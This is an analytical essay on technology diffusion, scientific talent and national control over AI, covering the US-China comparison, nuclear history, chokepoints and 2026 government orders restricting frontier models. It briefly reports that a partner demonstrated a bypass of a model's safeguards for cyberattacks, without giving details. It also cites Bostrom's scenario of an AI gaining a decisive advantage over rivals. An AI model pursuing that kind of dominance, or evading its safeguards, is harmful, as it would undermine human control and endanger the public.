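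By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country, according to Ding's Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. But in a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology, the Soviet Union ranked first at introducing inventions and last at spreading them. In 1969 the CIA judged that the average technology in use in every major Soviet industry was behind that of the United States or Western Europe.

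Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of *continuous casting* in the 1950s, a process in which a mill pours molten steel into a cooled mould and draws it out as one long solid strand. This saves the energy and metal that the mill would lose by casting separate ingots and reheating them. Yet in 1980 the process made only 10.7 percent of Soviet steel, compared with 59 percent of Japan's. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting production quotas, and stopping a mill to install new equipment put the quota at risk. Competition does not guarantee quick adoption, since American mills also made only about a fifth of their steel by continuous casting.

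The Soviet case therefore disproves the claim that abundant talent is enough for economic leadership, but it is much weaker evidence against the same claim about military power. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many land-based long-range nuclear missiles as the United States, despite a much smaller economy, because the state could direct its best people and materials to a single purpose.

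The Soviet example is also an imperfect guide to China, because Soviet factories did not face competitive pressure. A Chinese manufacturer usually has many domestic rivals, and if one of them cuts its costs with a new machine, the others have to respond.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding compared China's capacity for innovation with its capacity for diffusion by sorting into two groups the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes. The innovation indicators included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while the diffusion indicators included the links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

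China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9. Its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. On a separate index of access to and use of information and communications technology, China ranked 83rd and the United States 16th. Ding calls this shortfall a *diffusion deficit* and concludes that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower.

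Some of the deficit probably reflects China's size and income more than its institutions. A country of 1.4 billion people can produce three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets even if most of the country is poor, but access to technology is an average over the whole population. A large middle-income country will therefore tend to do well on measures of its top institutions and badly on measures of average access.

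The figures are also getting old. The 83rd place comes from a 2017 report, and Ding's count of universities covers 2020 and 2021. He counted those that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, which he took as the minimum for training competent AI engineers, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. Since 2019, the share of authors at the NeurIPS conference who work in China has risen from 11 to 41 percent, so the gap has probably narrowed, unless nearly all the new authors joined the same few universities.

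Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. In 2024 China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. It had about five times as many in operation as the United States, but only about a quarter more per person. China had fewer robots per factory worker, with about two for every 100 workers compared with three in the United States, because it has roughly 100 million factory workers to America's 13 million.

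### Who is using AI

The evidence on AI itself is contradictory. The table gives figures from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The McKinsey survey covers Greater China and North America, and KPMG compared China with its whole global sample.

| Measure | China | United States or comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 83% | 65% | CSIS |
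| AI use among survey respondents, 2025 (McKinsey) | 56% | 57% | CSIS |
| Working-age people using generative AI, 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% | CSIS |
| Firms with AI agents in their IT departments, 2026 (KPMG) | 81% | 69% | Xinhua |

China appears to lead the United States in surveys of whether organisations use AI, but to trail it in estimates of how many people do. The surveys tend to reach large firms, and a firm may answer yes even if only one team uses a chatbot. Microsoft estimates personal use from anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for differences between countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, so the Chinese figure is less certain than the American one.

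The result also depends on which people the researchers ask. In a Chinese survey released in November 2026, 97.5 percent of professionals used AI at least once a week. The recruitment website Zhaopin helped run the survey, and office workers who look for jobs online are hardly typical of the country. Even if Microsoft's figure of 15.4 percent is right, China had about 150 million users, 2.6 times as many as the United States at the time. The percentage matters more for growth in income per person, but the total may matter more to a company that learns from its users' behaviour.

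AI use in the United States is good evidence that a country can lead in inventing a technology without leading in its use. American companies make the best models, but the country ranked only 21st in the world for personal use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates reached 70.1 percent and Singapore 64.3 percent.

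Few firms had gained much from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. In a survey of 205 executives in China, almost half of the companies reported returns on AI below expectations (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026).

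The two countries may also end up ahead in different industries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of RAND Corporation research, reports that Chinese AI developers are more concentrated in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and American ones in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity. The United States also leads in cloud computing, and firms that already rent computing online can add AI without buying machines. The evidence no longer supports a large Chinese deficit in diffusion, though it does not show a clear Chinese lead.

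### Objections to the theory

Drezner, Wei and colleagues reviewed Ding's book in the journal Asia Policy (*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, 2025), and Ding replied. David Kang raised the objection closest to the population argument. Ding argues that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s, despite its lead in consumer electronics, because computers spread more widely through the American economy. Kang thinks Japan failed because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it can match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

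Ding replied that a country's power depends on its efficiency as well as its size, and that Japan came closer to matching America than China has. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent, while China's total output is now around 65 percent. But Japan had only about half of America's population, so 85 percent per person implies a total of about 43 percent. The figures probably conflict because the first adjusts for price differences and the second uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, though its output per person is only about a third as high. Japan was far more efficient than China is, as Ding says, but Kang is right that China's size has already given it a larger total output, relative to America's, than Japan ever had.

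Daniel Drezner objected that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, which makes the theory hard to apply. If green energy turns out to matter more than AI, a country that prepared for AI will have built the wrong institutions. Ding pointed to researchers who look for early signs in patents by counting how many kinds of invention mention a technology. AI would probably pass this test, since people already use it in many fields.

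Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen objected that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions spread technology well, so he risks judging them by the outcome they are supposed to explain. Ding acknowledged that the institutions had varied, from night lectures for mechanics in industrial Britain to computer science degrees in modern America, but said that all of them widened the base of engineering skill. It therefore remains uncertain whether China's new AI degrees will do the same. Wei and Solingen also asked whether dependence on foreign suppliers could slow diffusion. China's chip shortage is an example, because Chinese companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them.

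Ding makes an exception for supply chains and military power, which are the subjects closest to control. In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) similarly said that, for AI, his argument had less bearing on national security than on economic competition. A country can therefore lead in diffusion and growth while a rival keeps a few advanced weapons or components that nobody else can make.

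### How inventions cross borders

Publication is the easiest way for an invention to spread, as long as someone abroad has the skill to use it. Chinese laboratories learned from American papers in this way. Open-weight models spread faster than papers because the user receives a working product. The Decoder, citing Microsoft, reports that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. American firms already benefit from the work of Chinese researchers too. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, according to CSIS.

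Spies help too, but less than one might expect. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied the reports that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimated that without this espionage, the productivity gap between East and West Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. That is a substantial gain, yet East German industry still collapsed when it had to compete with the West. The stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the West German standard, probably because they had people who could use it.

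Weapons have become particularly hard to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compared two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany put a comparable ship into service less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed 12 years later, at first with Russian engines, even though China had access to stolen American designs and a global market for components. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons contain so many interacting parts that small errors can ruin them, and that much of the knowledge needed to avoid those errors exists only in the experience of the teams that built the weapons.

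This is good evidence that a lead in weapons can last a decade or more, but not that it lasts indefinitely. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20 and flown more advanced aircraft. The argument applies better to AI chips than to trained models. Chips are like fighter engines in that a factory needs years of practice to make them well. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copied it and had the chips to run it could use all its capabilities, but would still lack the skill to build the next one.

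### Armed forces and new technology

An army that possesses a technology may still use it badly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich countries can more easily meet the cost, and countries whose officers are willing to give up old habits can more easily reorganise.

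Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had better carrier forces. British admirals had treated carriers mainly as support for battleships, and the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars. Other navies could see how carriers worked, but few could afford them, and even fewer trained the pilots and crews to use them in large groups.

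On Horowitz's theory, AI software should spread quickly among armed forces because copies are cheap, but the forces that reorganise around it should gain the most. In *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of how electricity changed warfare, Ding and Allan Dafoe similarly argue that technologies like electricity affect armed forces broadly and after a long delay, and favour those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If AI works this way, Ding's exception for military power would be narrower, because diffusion would matter for armies as well as economies.

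Ding found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing research, facilities, people and money between companies and the armed forces, although American policymakers increasingly believe that China is better at this. Neither his comparison nor their belief covers a type of weapon so powerful that an army needs only a few, such as the first atomic bombs, which did not require the whole American military to reorganise.

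### Will AI spread like electricity?

Electric light and power went on sale in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1919. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

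In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and getting people to adopt the products. However fast the methods improve, firms still have to change how they work, and hospitals and power stations have to show that a new system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding likewise expects a "diffusion marathon".

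In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different possibility, that AI could give one actor a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether this could happen depends largely on how the speed of progress compares with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Bostrom found that the gap in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the leader could finish that transition before anyone else had started, whereas several countries would probably go through it together if it took decades.

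When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a follower further behind. Suppose that the follower is always eight months behind, at the upper end of recent estimates for Chinese models, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports. The leader's models can then do tasks four times as long as the follower's. If AI researchers sped up progress so that the length doubled every month, the leader's tasks would be 256 times as long (2 to the eighth power). A follower that shortened the delay by copying each advance faster, perhaps with AI researchers of its own, would fall much less far behind.

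Even a huge lead in AI models might not let a country dominate its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. But it had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant a terrible war. Bostrom's argument requires an AI system that could also plan how to use its advantage, and perhaps disable a rival's weapons before the rival could respond.

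The strongest objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI could do part of the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but an AI agent can already rewrite a company's software. Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI might speed up its own diffusion by replacing workers. But an agent cannot by itself approve a drug, build a power line or persuade a cautious manager to trust it.

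The gap between American and Chinese models and the productivity of firms that adopt AI would both help to tell the two futures apart. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023. If it does not grow as AI systems take over more of the research and progress speeds up, ideas are still spreading quickly enough to prevent a runaway lead. If firms that adopt AI see large productivity gains within a year or two, the delay that held back electricity has mostly gone. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4 percent over three years, which is much closer to the slow gains from electricity.

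The most important evidence would be an AI system that gives a government a large military advantage without being widely adopted. An intelligence agency that used AI to break into a rival's command systems would need the model, the chips and a few hundred skilled people, but the rest of the country could work as before. Slow adoption by businesses is therefore only weak evidence against a decisive advantage.

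A country also needs different kinds of talent in the two futures. If AI spreads over decades, it needs millions of engineers, technicians and managers who can put AI to work, and China's size could be a great advantage if it trains them well. If a short lead is enough, the outcome depends on the few thousand people working at the leading laboratories when progress speeds up, and on the chips they have then.

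## Who can command or withhold the technology

The few thousand people at the leading laboratories may determine which country has the best AI, but most of them have no say over who gets to use it. The fourth premise depends on the power to decide who uses the technology, which a government or company can get in four ways. It can own the firm that makes the technology and decide what to sell and to whom. It can have legal authority over the firm and order it to stop. It can control a chokepoint, something the firm cannot work without, and refuse to supply it. Or it can physically possess the system, which for AI means the chips and the file of trained parameters, or *weights*.

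Control over an AI system can be divided among several parties. A company in California may own a model that the US government can ban. The model may run on chips from a Taiwanese factory, in a data centre in a third country whose government could seize the building. National scientific talent helps a country gain some of these kinds of control much more than others.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

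Refugee physicists working in Britain helped to start the American atomic bomb project, and Britain later sent many of its own scientists to join it, receiving promises in return. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries agreed to pool their work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill agreed to continue cooperating after the war. Congress saw neither agreement, and American officials lost track of their copy of the Hyde Park agreement among Roosevelt's papers.

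On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act classified all information about designing and making nuclear weapons as "restricted data", whoever had worked it out, and stopped American officials from sharing it with any other country, including Britain. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if he and his colleagues had seen the Quebec Agreement.

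The U.S. Congress slowly relaxed the ban on sharing restricted data with other nations. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some sharing, but not of weapon designs. The 1954 version of the law, which appears in govinfo's *Policy of Commission*, still prohibited any exchange beyond listed exceptions until enforceable international safeguards existed.

Britain had supplied ideas and people to the atomic bomb project, but the factories, the plutonium and the legislature were American. Its scientists could take home what they remembered, but the Americans had kept almost all of them away from the plutonium plants at Hanford. Britain's best bargaining counter was uranium rather than science, because it shared a claim with the United States on ore from the Belgian Congo, the richest source then known. In January 1948 it let the Americans have two years of that ore and gave up its right of consent over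 the use of the bomb in exchange for a limited amount of technical information.

### Who owns the laboratory

Ownership can move abroad while the researchers stay at home. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Most of the staff kept working in London, so a count of researchers by country would still place them in Britain. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure but did not get one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, and the combined group makes the Gemini models. Britain gains jobs, taxes and trained people, but a company in California decides who may use Gemini.

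Canada's experience was similar. Canadian public money supported research on *deep learning*, which uses networks with many layers of artificial neurons, for years when few other funders would. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon followed. The three formed a company with no products and auctioned it. Google bought it for $44 million, bidding against Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu. Hinton stopped the bidding because he preferred Google, and the Canadian research would have gone to Beijing if he had preferred Baidu.

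Both countries had the talent but no companies rich enough to keep it. The British government also had much weaker powers over such sales in 2014 than it has now. Since January 2022, ministers have been able to block or reverse a foreign purchase of an AI company on grounds of national security. But blocking the sale would not have given DeepMind the money and computing power it wanted.

Money does not always buy control either, as Anthropic's share offering shows. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the company's October filing, which set out five classes of stock:

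| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | At most 49.9 percent in total |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent on almost everything |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them |

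The single share held by Anthropic's founders pays no dividends, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the public's votes. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, whereas the trust's share has no end date. Before the offering, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

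Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic but have almost no votes. Anthropic's four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a health charity, and none of them made their name in AI. Several of the founders did, so talent has brought control in this case, but to seven individuals. Jack Clark comes from Britain and Chris Olah from Canada, but their part in the founders' vote gives neither country any say in what Anthropic does.

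### The order to withdraw two models

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take its best models offline, and the company's founders and trustees could not prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Mythos 5 was for selected organisations and Fable 5 had extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

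The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. A partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated how to do this, and officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It disagreed with the order but complied.

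The legal basis was shaky. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a licence immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation, and it had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But export controls had never been used to restrict access to an AI model. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only the answers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found the regulations a poor fit.

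A court might have agreed, but Anthropic never asked one to rule. The company needs federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares, so a legally doubtful order could be nearly as effective as a sound one.

The department eased the ban in stages. Tech Policy Press reported that the department first let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Both models were available again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said it would give the government future frontier models to test before release.

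The episode also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". The rules grew out of a June executive order that Heath criticises in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. In October the administration had still not published the rules. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models they cover and whether they stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

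Washington therefore has nearly full control over who may use the models that American companies run on their own servers. It has this power because the companies are American, not through having more researchers than China. Talent contributed indirectly, since firms tend to start where good researchers and investors already are.

Using this power can also harm the country's own scientific workforce. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights themselves would barely affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but would shut out Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might be best able to fix the flaw. Many researchers who came from abroad to work in American AI have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a long ban would still affect the workforce that keeps American companies ahead.

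A government can also find it easier to forbid a use than to compel one. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by naming the company a "supply-chain risk". According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

### China and the sale of Manus

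China used its authority over people to reverse Meta's completed purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent that can carry out long tasks without supervision. Manus's founders are Chinese, but the company had moved to Singapore, and Meta finished buying it in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta had said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would stop operating in China. Those changes would have left China with little formal leverage over the company.

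In January China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's acquisition of Manus. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, the ministry considered whether a team and its know-how could count as a technology export. In March officials summoned the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, while their former colleagues went on working at Meta's Singapore offices (Quartz, 2026). On 27 April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026).

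By June some of Manus's early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August the company announced that it would be independent again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called a rare reversal for a deal of this kind. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that it had resumed normal operations under its founders by early September.

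Of these cases, Manus best supports the talent argument. Meta owned the company, which was legally based in Singapore, but China had trained the founders and could pressure them. A state that produces talent can thus gain leverage over technology its citizens develop abroad. But China also had leverage over Meta that did not depend on talent, since Chinese companies buy roughly a tenth of Meta's advertising.

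The method works much less well on people who stay away. If the founders had ignored the summons, China would have had to pressure Meta or the founders' relatives and investors. Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American company now have a reason to leave earlier and not return, so China may drive out some of the talent that gives it this power. An order to return the shares also can't remove whatever Meta's engineers had already learned from Manus.

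### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn such dependence into power. They observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

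Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iran's main banks under American and European pressure. This made it very hard for Iran to collect payment for its oil, a problem it could not have solved by training more economists.

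Advanced chips depend on two companies in small places. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells *extreme ultraviolet lithography* machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. The Netherlands has 18 million people and Taiwan 23 million, and neither has one of the largest AI workforces.

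ASML and TSMC both needed scientific talent, though much of it came from other countries. American national laboratories did a large part of the early research on extreme ultraviolet light, and an American firm that ASML later bought makes the light source. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, was born in mainland China, studied in the United States and spent 25 years at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips put up most of TSMC's original capital. Each company now has decades of accumulated skill at one very difficult task, which a rival cannot acquire simply by having more people with doctorates.

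The Dutch and the Taiwanese do not fully control what they hold either. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship one of these machines to China's largest chipmaker. In 2020 the United States required a licence for any factory in the world that used American equipment to make chips Huawei had designed. Taiwan's TSMC relied on such equipment, and it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

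China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, motors and weapons. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained small amounts of its rare earths. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend this rule and some American export restrictions for a year. Scientific talent helped China gain this position, though its thousands of AI researchers played no part. Xu Guangxian, a chemist who took his doctorate at Columbia University and returned to China in 1951, developed the theory that Chinese plants used to separate the metals cheaply. But cheap labour, state support and a tolerance for pollution also drove foreign refineries out of business.

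### Physical possession and published models

A country cannot always command the systems on its territory. In the late 1950s British bombers carried American nuclear bombs, but American officers kept custody of the bombs. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil and a factory that had built some of the missiles, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have bypassed the codes eventually. Ukraine gave up the warheads under a 1994 agreement.

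Anyone who has a copy of a trained AI model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Companies therefore guard the weights of their best models, and a company that publishes them can't regain the control it gives up.

If the Commerce Department had sent its June letter to a company that had released the same model with open weights, the company could have deleted the file from its website, but everyone who had already downloaded it could have kept using it. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and many will be outside the jurisdiction of any court that might enforce the licence terms. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints. The most obvious is chips, since a large model is of little use to anyone without hardware to run it. Even stopping publication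 in advance may be hard in the United States. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

Even if Chinese talent produces the best AI models, China may not control who uses them, because the leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models. If one of them overtook the American laboratories and published the weights of its new model, China would have the technological lead but very little power to deny the technology to anyone. It would keep some influence, because foreign companies that had built products on a Chinese model would want the next version and might accept the political limits that Chinese developers build into their models. But those companies could keep using the old version even if Beijing cut them off.

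Chinese laboratories could stop publishing their models once they were ahead. The copies already in circulation would lose their value as better models appeared, and China would control the newer ones. Publishing attracts users and outside developers to a company that is behind, so a company that takes the lead has less reason to continue.

### Whether talented countries escape in time

People who think talent decides who controls a technology argue that laws and chokepoints only delay a country that has enough good scientists. The history of nuclear weapons largely supports them.

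| Weapon | Starting point | First successful test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | First American test, July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | McMahon Act, August 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years |
| British hydrogen bomb | First American test, November 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years |
| Chinese atomic bomb | Soviet Union withdraws its help, June 1959 | October 1964 | 5 years |

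The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than American officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it could take 20 years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. In July 1949 the CIA's best guess was the middle of 1953. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe. It also had spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked at Los Alamos with the British scientists. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it could use what the spies sent only because it had first-rate physicists of its own.

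Britain's scientific talent also helped it regain the access to American nuclear secrets that it had lost under the McMahon Act. In July 1958, eight months after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, it signed an agreement with the United States to share nuclear designs and materials. By then the Americans had little reason to keep British scientists out, since there was not much left to protect and they could benefit from working with them.

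In all these cases, however, the target was fixed. An atomic bomb of the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1952, so Britain needed only to reach the point that the Americans had passed seven years earlier. Chips keep improving. If a country is D years behind the leader and covers s years' worth of the leader's progress each year, it reaches the leader's present position after D/s years. It draws level only after D/(s − 1) years, because the leader is also advancing. A country that is ten years behind and progresses twice as fast as the leader reaches the leader's present position in five years and draws level in ten. If it progresses only one and a half times as fast, it needs about seven years to reach that position and 20 to draw level.

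The Soviet Union's computer industry shows how badly a country can fare when it tries to replace technology that others withhold. It had superb mathematicians and physicists, but from 1949 the United States and its allies restricted the technology it could buy. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's computers, and their chipmakers copied American chips. By the time they could produce one design in quantity, American firms were selling a better one. The Soviet Union was still years behind when it collapsed, more than four decades after the restrictions began.

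China has advantages the Soviet Union lacked, including competing companies and a huge market for electronics. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with the help of former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates are roughly nine and eleven years after the Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML was already selling a more advanced generation of the machine. The role of the former ASML engineers also supports the talent view, since China recruited people with skill that published research leaves out.

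China can get around the chokepoint without matching the most advanced chips, because larger numbers of older chips can do much of the same work using more electricity. A reasonable guess is that a determined country with many good engineers needs five to ten years to get around a chokepoint in a complicated technology, and longer to match the leaders.

The importance of a delay that long depends on what the country holding the chokepoint can do in the meantime. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and changed surprisingly little. Britain lost some influence over its closest ally, the United States, during its six years without a bomb, but the United States was also protecting it. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, Chinese companies would lose a good deal of business during ten years of scarce chips, but they could still use models only months behind the best.

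The same delay would be far more serious if AI systems took over research and progress sped up. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in five years, an increase of about 33,000-fold. Extending a trend that far makes for an unreliable forecast, but even at half the pace the increase would be about 180-fold. A country that expected to have good chips in 2031 could find that the contest over advanced AI had ended before then.

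A country can also escape another's control over a technology without gaining that control itself. After 1952 the United States could no longer keep Britain from having the bomb, but Britain had no more say than before over American bombs, and it was still vulnerable to other kinds of pressure. When Britain and France invaded Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States forced Britain to withdraw by blocking the emergency loans it needed to support the pound. The Soviet bomb likewise ended the American monopoly but did not give the Soviet Union a monopoly of its own. As more countries acquire the scientists to build a technology themselves, it becomes harder for any of them, even the one with the most scientists, to withhold it from the rest.
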